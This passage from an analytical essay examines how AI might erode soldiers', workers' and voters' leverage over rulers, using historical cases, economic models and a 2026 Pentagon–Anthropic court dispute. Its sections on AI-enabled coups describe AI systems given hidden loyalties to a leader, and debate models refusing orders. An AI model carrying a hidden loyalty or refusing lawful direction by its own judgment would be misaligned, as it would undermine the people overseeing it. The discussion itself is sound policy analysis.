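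South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law late on 3 December 2024 and sent troops and police to the National Assembly. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag lawmakers out, but that he had not. A colonel testified that he had told reinforcements not to cross a bridge on the way to the Assembly. Yoon denied ordering anyone to remove lawmakers. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 lawmakers, some of whom had climbed a fence to get in, voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it credited the Assembly's success partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

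Open mutiny played a small part in these events. People waited for clearer instructions, moved slowly or found reasons not to act, and the delay gave the other side time. Machines that carried out orders at once would remove that delay.

The Chinese government declared martial law in Beijing on 20 May 1989. Residents blocked the first columns of troops, but the delay did not save the protesters. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead it into the city. His soldiers went in under other officers, and a military court later sentenced him to five years in prison. The government also brought in units from several distant regions. On the night of 3 June the troops shot their way to Tiananmen Square. Estimates of the dead range from a few hundred to several thousand.

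Bahrain's government had recruited forces with few ties to the people they would have to control. The royal family is Sunni and most citizens are Shia, but the army and police take few Shia and have recruited many Sunnis from countries such as Pakistan, Jordan and Yemen. When mass protests began in February 2011, the security forces fired on demonstrators, and no large group changed sides. In March, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent about 1,500 troops and police to support the government, which then crushed the protests. The foreign recruits took the place of citizens who might have refused orders, much as slave soldiers had for medieval sultans.

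Soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd may not want the crowd to govern. In Egypt, the army's leverage belonged to its commanders throughout the events of 2011 to 2013. The army declined to save President Hosni Mubarak in early 2011, then overthrew his elected successor in July 2013. The following month, the security forces killed at least 800 people while clearing a protest camp in Cairo.

### How much defections matter

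The most widely quoted figures on such refusals come from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. Their book *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which tried to overthrow a government or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. The largest nonviolent campaigns had about a 60 per cent chance of causing defections in the security forces, a far higher chance than the smallest had. Chenoweth and Stephan estimated in a 2008 article that defections made a nonviolent campaign 46 times as likely to succeed.

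The figure of 46 makes sense as a ratio of odds. The probability of success can't have been 46 times as high, since more than half of all nonviolent campaigns succeeded. If a campaign has a 20 per cent chance of success, its odds are 1 to 4. Multiplying them by 46 gives odds of 46 to 4, or a 92 per cent chance.

Defections alone still could not plausibly explain an effect that large. Soldiers often desert a government because they think it is about to fall, so some defections result from a campaign's success rather than cause it. The data also leave out campaigns that never reached 1,000 participants, including many that the police broke up early. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley showed in 2018 that many supposedly nonviolent uprisings had involved rioting or attacks on police stations, which makes it harder to credit nonviolence with winning soldiers over.

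The figures may also be out of date. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, and suggested that governments had learned to deal with them, partly through digital surveillance. There is fairly good evidence that mass campaigns seldom win while the security forces remain united, but we cannot infer from it how many campaigns would have failed if a few more officers had obeyed.

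### Surveillance, policing and paperwork

In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 inhabitants, and well over 150,000 informants. Even with that many people, it could not listen to everyone. A government needs few people to run AI that can transcribe phone calls, recognise faces and search the messages of a whole population.

Some evidence suggests that facial-recognition technology helps governments prevent unrest. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues found that local authorities in China bought more of the technology after protests. Good weather normally makes protests more likely, but it had less effect in places that had already bought more of it. Police still had to make the arrests, and the study did not test whether these places could manage with fewer officers.

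Surveillance can weaken a crowd's leverage long before robots can make arrests, because early warning lets a government act with fewer, more loyal police. Suppose an arrest takes four officers. A government that identifies 20 organisers before a march needs 80 officers and can choose the most loyal. If it waits until 70,000 people are in the street, it needs thousands of officers, many of whom will have friends or relatives in the crowd.

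Officials can also refuse, usually out of public view. In September 1972 President Nixon's lawyer, John Dean, gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the American tax service, a list of hundreds of political opponents and asked him to investigate them. Walters consulted the treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked the list in a safe. If software had chosen whom to audit, the White House would have needed only the cooperation of whoever controlled the software's settings.

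A year later Nixon ordered the attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general refused and resigned, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line dismissed the prosecutor. The departures caused a public outcry that helped to end Nixon's presidency. Refusal can therefore alert the public even when someone else carries out the order. If an AI system refused and a technician quietly replaced it, the public might never find out.

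### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy, because it could replace the many willing people a coup has always needed. They are most concerned about three situations. AI systems in government might be loyal to a particular leader instead of to the law, AI systems might have a hidden loyalty that somebody gave them during development, or a few people might have sole access to AI far more capable than anyone else's. A head of state, a military commander or the head of an AI company could lead such a coup.

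80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* makes a similar case but also gives reasons why power might stay dispersed. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies. Competition between AI companies could leave many groups with similar systems, and most people in power would lose from a takeover, so they have reason to prevent one.

Nobody can estimate the probability from past cases, because no coup has relied on machines in this way. The historical record does support the premise that plotters need cooperation. In Moscow, the heads of the army and the KGB were both in the plot and still could not get their forces to storm a single building. The argument depends most on how soon machines can do the physical work of an army, and drones still need large ground crews. That timing matters less if surveillance and persuasion can keep opponents from organising.

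### Safeguards and their weak points

One safeguard is to require human command. American military policy already says that commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This might prevent a machine from attacking by mistake, but it is much less useful against a general who wants to seize power, because the general would be the human in command.

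It therefore matters how many people have to agree. Suppose that each person in a chain of command has a 30 per cent chance of refusing an illegal order, that they decide independently, and that one refusal is enough to stop it. One person would stop the order 30 per cent of the time, a chain of five 83 per cent, and a chain of ten 97 per cent. These figures are too optimistic, because real people don't decide independently and commanders can often replace those who refuse, as Xu's case shows. Still, replacing eight of ten people with machines could weaken the check considerably, even if the remaining two had to approve every order.

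Copies of an AI model would tend to respond alike to the same order, so a flaw in one is probably a flaw in all. This is an argument for dispersing authority. A government could buy its systems from several developers, keep the police and the army under separate control, and make sure that no single office could change every system's instructions. Davidson and colleagues also want legislatures, courts and outside auditors to have access to capable AI to supervise the people who use it in government. These measures cost money and slow decisions down, and a government that fears a foreign rival will be tempted to skip them.

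Another proposal, from Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues in *Law-Following AI* (2025), is that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break important laws, whoever gives the order. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which would do whatever their user wanted as long as the user could get away with it. An AI soldier or official designed to follow the law could be a better check than a human, because it would not get frightened and nobody could threaten its family or offer it a promotion.

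The hardest part is deciding what the law requires. South Korea's constitution allows a president to declare martial law, and the Constitutional Court took four months to rule that Yoon had done so illegally, while an AI system would have had minutes to decide whether to enforce his declaration. One possible rule is for the system to obey only narrow orders when the law is in serious doubt, and never to act against a parliament or a court. But the rule would have to be in place before the crisis, and a president who controlled the system's training might remove it.

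Obeying the law also doesn't protect people when the law itself is used to repress them. The troops in Beijing were enforcing martial law that the Chinese government had declared. After reunification, German courts convicted former East German border guards of killing people who tried to escape, and rejected the defence that East German law had allowed it. The courts expected the guards to have recognised that some orders were too unjust to obey. Few people would want every AI system to make that judgement for itself, so law-following AI would prevent illegal seizures of power much better than legal oppression.

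Somebody also has to decide which orders the machine refuses. If the government decides, it can weaken the limits on its own conduct, and if the private company that builds the machine decides, it gains some control over the state.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

This problem reached the American courts in 2026, in a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over its model Claude. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

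Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with information about Americans, so a use might be lawful and still dangerous. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth objected to a private company having what he called a veto over military operations. Executives, unlike elected leaders, do not answer to voters. The Pentagon also feared that a model might fail during an operation because its developer disapproved. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a similar argument for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to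 a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to declare the company a supply chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with it. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which led to two court cases.

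Judge Rita Lin, who heard the Californian case, ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair hearing. The law in that case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would. The company could not see how the military used Claude, or change or switch off a model once it was in place. The restrictions existed only in the contract. Lin also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

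The federal appeals court in Washington decided the other case for the Pentagon on 25 September, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's account of the opinion, explains that the court applied a 2018 law with a broader definition. The majority held that a supplier could be a risk without a bad motive. It reasoned that Anthropic might be unable to reach a model already in use, but it shaped each new version through training, and the military could not keep using old versions indefinitely. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

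Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as covering deliberate and deceptive subversion, whereas Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same designation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still going on in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed several rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

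The two rulings rest on different laws, so they don't directly contradict each other on what a supply chain risk is, but they disagree about why the government acted. Neither gives a company the right to decide how the military uses its product. A supplier can set terms, and the Pentagon can buy from someone else. The remaining dispute is over how far the government may punish a supplier for insisting on its terms.

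Anthropic's position resembled that of an officer who refuses an order, and like the officer, it could be replaced. Its rival OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. One company's refusal matters only if the other companies are worse or also refuse, and a few executives whom the public did not choose make the decision. Such a refusal is a poor replacement for thousands of soldiers and officials who could each have said no.

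The appeals court's reasoning could also affect law-following AI. A model that refused only illegal orders would be compatible with "all lawful uses", at least on paper. But if training a model to refuse some orders can make its developer a security risk, developers will hesitate to add any refusal the Pentagon might dislike, especially where the law is unclear.

Congress could write limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. Those limits would bind every supplier and come from elected representatives instead of a company's terms of service. That would answer both Hegseth's objection about unelected executives and Amodei's complaint that the law is out of date. Somebody would still have to detect violations inside classified systems. Anthropic couldn't see how the military was using Claude, so the job would fall to inspectors with security clearance and the soldiers and officials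 who still worked there.

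## Workers' power to strike and the value of their skills

Most adults work, and their employers would lose money if they stopped. That gives leverage to many more people than will ever be in a position to refuse an order to storm a parliament. Workers have used it to win better pay, and sometimes the vote. AI could change both how much employers would lose without their workers and how well workers could manage without their employers.

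### How a machine changes a wage

Suppose a worker produces goods worth 100 a day and could earn 30 elsewhere. The employer would pay anything up to 100, and the worker would accept anything above 30. If they split the difference of 70 equally, the wage is 30 + 35 = 65. The employer keeps the other 35 and would lose it if the worker left.

Now suppose a machine can do the same job for 40. The employer won't pay a person more than that, and the worker can get 30 elsewhere, so only 10 is left to split and the wage falls to 35. The worker produces as much as before, but leaving would now cost the employer only 5. If the machine costs 20, the employer will offer at most 20, which is less than the worker can get elsewhere, so no wage suits them both.

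| Situation | Most the employer would pay | Worker's alternative | Wage | Employer's loss if the worker leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 100 | 30 | 65 | 35 |
| Machine costs 40 | 40 | 30 | 35 | 5 |
| Machine costs 20 | 20 | 30 | Not hired | 0 |
| Machine costs 20 and other jobs pay less too | 20 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| AI doubles the worker's output but can't replace the worker | 200 | 30 | 115 | 85 |

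Past machines usually replaced workers in one trade, and those workers could look for work in another. AI might lower pay in many trades at once. In the fourth row, the worker's alternative falls to 10, and the worker takes the old job back for 15. Widespread automation could therefore leave most people employed, but with low wages and little leverage. But if AI makes people more productive and still depends on them, as in the last row, their pay rises and so does the harm they could do by leaving.

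Employers can often replace a worker with another worker as well as with a machine. Factories in nineteenth-century Britain needed huge numbers of people, but the tasks were so simple that it hardly mattered who did them. Boix (2023), in *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism*, reports that labour's share of British national income fell from around 60 per cent in 1800 to 45 per cent by 1845, and that British men were shorter on average in 1850 than in 1760. Employers could easily replace one mill hand, but not all of them at once, which is why workers formed unions.

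### Scarce workers after the Black Death

The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century. The surviving workers were harder to replace, so we would expect their pay to rise, as in the wage example. The English government tried to prevent this with the Statute of Labourers of 1351, which held wages at their level before the plague, and courts fined workers who left for better pay. Many workers moved anyway, because the higher wage was worth the fine. Landlords as a group wanted low wages, but each also needed workers to bring in the harvest, so they began to outbid one another. About half of England's people were serfs in 1300, about 35 per cent in 1400, and hardly any by 1500.

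In much of eastern Europe, landlords responded to a shortage of workers by stopping peasants from leaving and making them work more unpaid days on the landlord's fields. Serfdom lasted there until the nineteenth century. Landlords in both regions badly needed workers, but only some of the workers gained from it.

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models an employer who offers a worker a contract and also decides how much to spend on coercion. Coercion, which the paper calls "guns", includes guards, the confiscation of identity papers and influence over the local courts. A worker who turns the contract down gets *u* − *g*, where *u* is the value of the worker's best alternative and *g* is the harm the employer can do before the worker gets away. The threat makes the worker willing to accept worse terms, so the employer can get more effort for less pay.

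Scarcity of workers then has two opposite effects on coercion. With fewer workers, less grain reaches the market and its price, *P*, rises, so each worker's effort is worth more and the landlord has more reason to use force. But other employers are short of workers too, so *u* rises and holding people against their will becomes more expensive. Scarcity increases coercion when it raises *P* more than it raises *u*.

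Suppose that before the plague *P* is 100 and *u* is 30 everywhere, a gap of 70. In the west, *P* rises to 110, but *u* doubles to 60 because towns are very short of labour. The gap shrinks to 50, and landlords use less force. In the east, *P* rises to 130 because western Europe is buying eastern grain, while *u* rises only to 35 because towns are few and weak. The gap grows to 95, and landlords use more force. These numbers are invented, but Acemoglu and Wolitzky do attribute the difference to the grain trade and the weakness of eastern towns. Politics may also have mattered. Many eastern rulers relied on nobles for military support and in return let them bind their peasants to the land, whereas western rulers increasingly paid for armies out of taxes.

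Coercion also reverses some normal incentives. People in an ordinary labour market do better with a more productive employer, but in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model coerced workers do worse, because that employer gains more from their effort and so spends more on force. Coerced workers gain by learning skills they could use elsewhere, but they lose by becoming more valuable to their present master. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that this is one reason slavery has been common in heavy labour and rarer in work that needs care and skill.

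*Contagious coercion* (Raster 2023) provides some direct evidence from eastern Europe. It compares thousands of records of what Estonian serfs owed their landlords with deaths from three plagues. The worst plague, in 1710–12, killed more than half the population. Some manors lost everyone and others nobody, and within a county the death rate had no clear connection with a manor's soil, livestock or distance from roads. Landlords afterwards demanded more work where the population had fallen more. A fall one standard deviation larger went with an increase of about two to five days of work a week on a six-hectare plot, which two to four households would share. The average was already about 27 days. The earlier plagues had a much smaller effect.

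Estonian serfs had few alternatives because German-speaking landowners controlled the towns, returned runaways to one another and could recognise Estonians by their language. Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards (2021) also found that Bohemian villages with scarcer labour had more coercion in 1757. Neither the Estonian nor the Bohemian study covers western Europe, so they support the explanation for eastern Europe better than the comparison between east and west.

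AI would make labour abundant instead of scarce, which reverses both effects. If people's work were worth almost nothing, nobody would gain much by forcing them to do it, but they might also lose their place altogether. After the Baltic landowners abolished serfdom in 1816–19, they evicted many of the peasants they no longer had to keep. The risk may be different in the years before labour loses its value. If AI destroyed people's alternatives before it could do their present jobs, *u* would fall faster than *P*, and employers would have more reason to trap them.

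### Striking for the vote

Workers who are free to strike can demand political rights as well as money. Until 1893 only about 2 per cent of Belgians could vote, because voters had to pay a minimum amount of tax. On 11 April that year, parliament refused to give all men the vote, and the next day the Belgian Workers' Party called a general strike. Miners and factory workers went on strike and marched, and police armed with sabres charged at them, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, a collection of case histories from Swarthmore College. Strikers and civic guards died in the fighting. On 18 April parliament gave in, and the electorate grew to 21 per cent of the population.

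The concession was limited because men with property or higher education and many fathers of families received extra votes, up to a maximum of three votes each. In the next election the Socialists won 17 per cent of the vote, while the Catholic party kept its majority. The Belgian Senate's *1893 à 1918* adds that Catholics and Liberals introduced proportional representation in 1899 partly because they feared that the Socialists might otherwise win a majority of seats.

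Two more general strikes, for equal votes, achieved less. The Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Belgian workers general strike end plurality voting system 1902* describes the first, in which about 300,000 people stopped work in April 1902. Parliament voted against them, the civic guard shot six demonstrators dead in Leuven, and the party called off the strike. In 1913 the organisers prepared for months, raised money and sent some of the strikers' children abroad. More than 400,000 workers took part, and the large factories closed, but the railways, trams, gasworks and power stations kept running. After two weeks the government agreed only that a commission could discuss the parliamentary vote. Belgian men got equal votes in 1919, after the war and the German occupation, but women could not vote in parliamentary elections until after 1948.

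Employers needed Belgian workers just as much in 1902 as in 1893. But a strike costs both sides money every day, and workers usually have less of it. The 1913 strike cost Belgian workers 10 to 12 million francs in wages. The government had also seen that it could survive a general strike. In Finland, a general strike in 1905 led within a year to votes for all men and women, but Finland then belonged to Russia, where the tsar was facing a revolution. Strikes for the vote seem to have worked best when rulers feared that something worse would follow.

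In *Who Revolts?*, Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019) recorded which social group dominated each major anti-government movement worldwide between 1900 and 2006, then checked whether democracy followed. It followed most often when industrial workers led, and this held after allowing for other explanations. The evidence for middle-class movements was mixed, and movements led by peasants rarely brought democracy. In a summary of the study, *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries* (2019), they contrast Tunisia, where organised labour helped to lead the 2011 uprising, with Egypt, where the movement relied more on urban professionals. Tunisia became a democracy for some years and Egypt did not.

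Dahlum and colleagues think industrial workers succeed because they want democracy and have unions, foreign allies and political parties to help them fight for it. Peasants did necessary work too, but they lived far apart and found it harder to act together. If workers' influence comes from organisation, they might keep some of it after their labour loses its value, as long as their unions survive. But people pay union dues mainly because unions get them better terms from employers, so a union that could no longer do that would probably shrink.

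### Coal miners and oil workers

In *Carbon democracy*, Mitchell (2009) argues that a country's source of energy affected how much power its workers had. By the late nineteenth century, industrial countries ran on coal. Digging it took large numbers of miners, who worked in small groups underground, where managers could seldom watch them. Trains carried the coal along a few fixed lines to factories, ports and power stations. Miners, railwaymen and dockers could each stop the flow, and when they cooperated they could stop almost everything. In a passage quoted in *Democracy and fossil fuels*, a blog post on his later book, Mitchell writes that people had always had demands but had lacked "an effective way of forcing the powerful to listen".

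Oil production needs fewer workers than coal mining, and they work above ground, where managers can watch them. Pumps move the oil through pipelines, without railwaymen, and a tanker can change course if one port closes. Mitchell argues that American and European governments encouraged the switch from coal to oil after the Second World War partly to weaken the miners.

The link between coal and workers' political power has many exceptions. Strikes by oil workers helped to bring down the Shah of Iran. China, which mines about half the world's coal, is not a democracy, and neither was the Soviet Union, which had millions of workers in mines and heavy industry. New Zealand and Norway gave most adults the vote early, although neither depended on large numbers of coal miners. Coal may have given workers power, but they also needed the freedom to organise, which the Chinese and Soviet governments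 took away.

The history of British miners fits the argument better, because they struck both before and after the government had a substitute for their work. In early 1972 they struck for higher pay, and within weeks power cuts had forced the government to give way. In 1974 another strike led the prime minister, Edward Heath, to call an election, which he lost. Margaret Thatcher's government then built up large stocks of coal and prepared power stations to burn more oil. When the miners struck again in March 1984, there were no power cuts, partly because miners in Nottinghamshire kept working. The strikers went back a year later without winning any concessions. Britain still got most of its electricity from coal in normal times, but the government could now do without the strikers' coal for long enough to defeat the strike.

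Labban (2013), in *Book Review*, criticises Mitchell's proposal that ordinary citizens take a greater part in debates about energy, nature and technology. Labban thinks this remedy stays within the limits of the political system Mitchell describes. It also gives citizens a voice but nothing like the miners' ability to turn off the power.

AI also has bottlenecks, such as chip factories, power lines and data centres, but few people work at them. In July 2024 thousands of workers at Samsung Electronics in South Korea began the first strike in the company's history. Samsung said the strike did not disrupt production, and much of the work in its chip factories is automated. Any leverage would belong to a few technicians, as in an automated army. Britain, by contrast, had over a million miners in 1914, and they voted and campaigned alongside other workers.

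### Why states send children to school

Employers' need for skills may also be why ordinary people got schools. Von Knebel describes the theory that democracy became more attractive to elites in Britain and the United States in the late nineteenth century, as owners of capital came to depend on educated workers and began to profit from spending on schools for the poor. But he points out that the gains were spread over the whole economy and took decades to arrive, so no single factory owner had much reason to pay for the schools.

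According to Boix, the first factories replaced craftsmen with unskilled workers, and the share of skilled workers in American manufacturing fell from 39 per cent in 1850 to 23 per cent in 1910. Electricity and the assembly line reversed this. Factories now needed people who could read instructions and repair machines, and large companies needed clerks and managers. Wages rose, especially for middle earners, and incomes became more equal. Boix argues that this made democracy safer for the rich, because fairly well-off voters had less reason to take their property.

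The timing does not fit this theory well. Many European countries gave all men the vote by 1919, when assembly lines were still rare there. By 1940 the number of countries with competitive elections and votes for all men had fallen from 28 to 13. The demand for semi-skilled workers may better explain why democracy was so stable in rich countries after 1945 than how those countries became democratic.

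The political scientist Agustina Paglayan has challenged the idea that democracy brought about mass schooling. In a 2021 study of 109 countries over two centuries, she found that states began to control primary schooling, on average, almost a century before they became democratic. In three-quarters of the countries, most children already had access to primary school by the time democracy arrived. Democracy increased enrolment where most children had still been out of school, but such cases were rare.

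Paglayan argues that rulers expanded primary schooling because they wanted obedient subjects. In 2022 she showed that primary schooling in Europe and Latin America tended to expand after civil wars. After a civil war in Chile in 1859, the government built up schooling in the provinces that had rebelled, and its officials wrote about the need to teach respect for authority. Prussia made schooling compulsory in 1763, long before it had much industry. England, the first industrial country, did not make schooling compulsory until 1880.

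The demand for skills still mattered in some places. When William Forster introduced England's Education Act in 1870, he told Parliament that the country's industrial prosperity depended on elementary schooling and that people who had recently gained the vote needed education. Oded Galor and Omer Moav found in 2006 that members of parliament from areas with more skilled industries were more likely to support the 1902 act that expanded secondary schools. Overall, the evidence suggests that rulers often started primary schools to keep order, and that the need for skilled workers did more for secondary and technical education.

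If so, AI might not lead governments to close schools. A government that no longer needed engineers could still want children to learn loyalty and good behaviour, and parents would want somewhere safe to send them. But the government would have less reason to pay for the kind of education that also helps people to organise, earn a living abroad or argue with officials.

### Young workers and unions

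AI could weaken workers' leverage well before it causes mass dismissals, because a company can stop hiring. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found signs of this in the payroll records of millions of Americans. Since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to others. Employment of older workers in the same occupations showed no such decline. The decline was concentrated in jobs where people used AI to do the work for them, rather than in jobs where it mostly helped them do it.

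Other explanations are possible, since interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard compared official records of pay and hours for workers in exposed occupations and found almost no effect of AI chatbots up to 2024. Both results can be right, because a company may hire fewer beginners without changing the pay of the people it already employs. That would still affect workers' leverage, because unions can strike over dismissals but the people a company never hires are not their members.

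Few people in exposed jobs belong to a union. About 10 per cent of American employees belong to one, down from roughly a third in the early 1950s, and in private companies the figure is only about 6 per cent. In Denmark and Sweden, around two-thirds of employees are members. Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, fear a vicious circle in which inequality weakens democracy and a weaker democracy does less about inequality. They recommend helping workers to form unions and giving them a say in how their employers use technology, above all in office jobs. They also want governments to steer research towards AI that helps workers, and to stop taxing employers more for hiring a person than for buying a machine.

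In Germany, employees can elect a works council, which must agree before a company introduces software that can monitor staff. Since 2021, the council has also been able to bring in an expert when it has to assess AI. If a company wants to replace a large part of its staff, the council can usually force it to pay compensation but can't forbid the change.

### Contracts that limit automation

Some American unions have won limits on automation by striking or threatening to strike. They chose different methods:

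- Film and television writers struck for 148 days in 2023. Their three-year contract said that AI could not count as a writer, that studios could not make writers use it, and that studios had to tell writers when they handed over material that AI had produced.
- Hotel and casino workers in Las Vegas came close to striking in 2023. Their union, the Culinary Union, won six months' notice of new technology that threatened jobs, and severance pay of 2,000 dollars for each year of service for people who lost their jobs to it.
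- Dockworkers on the American east and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024. They won a pay rise of about 62 per cent over six years, and in early 2025 a ban on fully automated equipment until 2030. Ports can still add partly automated cranes, but have to protect or add jobs when they do.

The writers' contract protected their role in writing programmes but did not guarantee them any work. According to their union, television writing jobs fell by about 42 per cent in the 2023–24 season. The strike partly caused the fall, but studios had also decided to make fewer programmes. The contract expired in May 2026, so the writers had to bargain again after the software had become much better.

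Severance pay adds a one-time cost to replacing a worker. Suppose a hotel worker with ten years' service costs 60,000 dollars a year, and a machine could do the job for 20,000. The employer would owe 20,000 dollars in severance and save 40,000 a year, so the payment would delay the decision by about six months. To keep the worker for ten years, the severance would have to be closer to 400,000 dollars.

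The dockworkers had the strongest position. Ships can't unload themselves, a port can't move, and a rival would need years to build another nearby. In December 2024, President-elect Donald Trump also publicly sided with them against automation. A union of translators would have few of these advantages, because customers who dislike its terms can get the same text within minutes from a machine or another country.

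### How long a contract can hold

In the wage example, a contract might oblige an employer to keep paying a worker 65 a day when a machine would do the job for 20. Honouring it would cost the employer an extra 45 a day. A new competitor with no such contract could charge much less, and the first company might go bankrupt while still employing its workers. A contract therefore lasts longest where it covers the whole industry and customers can't go elsewhere.

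Even a contract that everyone honours usually protects the people who hold the jobs now without preserving those jobs for later workers. In 1960 dockworkers on the American west coast agreed to let employers mechanise. In return the employers promised not to lay off registered workers and paid 29 million dollars over five and a half years, much of it for early retirement. Containers then let the ports handle far more cargo with fewer people. If 4 per cent of a workforce retire each year and nobody replaces them, about two-thirds are left after ten years and 44 per cent after twenty. The ports still couldn't run without the remaining west coast dockworkers, so this much smaller group kept its leverage and became some of the best-paid manual workers in the country.

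Printers on Fleet Street, the centre of Britain's newspaper industry, lost their bargaining power almost overnight. Their unions had controlled hiring for decades, and they could bargain hard because a newspaper that misses a night's printing loses that day's sales for good. Rupert Murdoch's company secretly equipped a new plant at Wapping in east London, where journalists could type their articles straight into computers. When about 5,500 workers went on strike in January 1986, the company dismissed them and printed its papers at Wapping with members of another union. The strikers held out for a year and did not get their jobs back.

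AI could make preparations like Murdoch's much easier to hide, since a company can test software on its own staff's work without building anything. Unions therefore have good reason to bargain early, while a strike would still hurt. They could ask for things that last longer than a job guarantee, such as shares in the company or seats on its board. The east coast dockworkers' ban runs out in September 2030. If machines can unload a ship without the dockworkers by then, threatening another strike will do little to renew the ban, and the dockworkers will need politicians who still have a reason to help them.

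## Elections and why those in power obey the result

Politicians need votes, and no country lets a machine cast one. Machines may take over jobs such as unloading ships and writing candidates' speeches, but the vote of someone without a job still counts as much as a surgeon's. Votes also do well on the other tests of leverage, because nearly every adult has one, voters can withdraw their support together on a known date, and the secret ballot makes it hard to force anyone's choice.

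All this leverage disappears if the loser ignores the result. In December 2016 Yahya Jammeh, who had ruled the Gambia for 22 years, lost an election and conceded on television, but a week later he rejected the result. He left the country in January, after neighbouring states sent in troops. Most losing incumbents leave without military intervention, and political scientists disagree about why.

### Votes as a measure of strength

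One explanation is self-interest. In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), Przeworski argues that the losers of an election might gain in the short run by rebelling, but do better to wait if they have a good enough chance of winning later. The winners hold the next election because cancelling it could start a fight. A coin toss could keep the peace in the same way, but voting, which Przeworski calls "flexing muscles", also gives both sides information about their relative strength. If people are about equally strong and well armed, the side with more votes would probably win a fight, so the losers learn that a rebellion would probably fail.

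Fearon (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, puts the argument into a formula. A rich party and a poor party can hold elections or fight for permanent control. The rich party wins elections with probability *p* and would win a fight with probability *q*. A fight destroys a share *a* of what the winner gets. Both parties prefer elections if

(1 − *a*) × *q* ≤ *p* ≤ (1 − *a*) × *q* + *a*.

If *p* is lower than this, the rich do better by fighting, and if it is higher, the poor do. The numbers in the table are invented.

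| Rich party's chance of winning a fight | Share that a fight destroys | Rich party's chance of winning an election, if both sides are to accept elections |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 35% to 65% |
| 95% | 30% | 67% to 97% |
| 95% | 5% | 90% to 95% |

If automated weapons made the rich party almost certain to win a fight, it would accept elections only if it expected to win at least two-thirds of them. If the weapons also made the fight less destructive, that share would rise to nine in ten, so the country could keep holding elections that the rich party nearly always won.

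Przeworski accepts that votes stop showing which side would win a fight once fighting becomes professional and technical. Rich countries reached that point long ago, yet governments with powerful armies still leave office when they lose elections. This counts against the simplest version of the theory. The number of people on each side may still matter indirectly, as long as armies consist of people who might refuse to fight the majority.

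Force can also influence how people vote. Bas and Stone, in *Probabilistic Democracy*, find that voters often re-elect leaders for fear of the conflict that might follow a defeat. In 1997 Liberians gave about 75 per cent of their votes to Charles Taylor, the warlord who had started their civil war, and many said they feared he would restart it if he lost. Whoever controlled an automated army might win an honestly counted election in the same way.

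Fearon's main objection is that Przeworski's argument does not explain why anyone would hold elections. If two parties only want to share power without fighting, they could take turns, or agree on a fixed division of the benefits. From 1958 to 1974, for example, Colombia's two main parties alternated the presidency and split government posts equally, whatever the voters thought. So powerful groups can keep the peace among themselves without giving ordinary people a real choice.

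### Elections as a signal to act together

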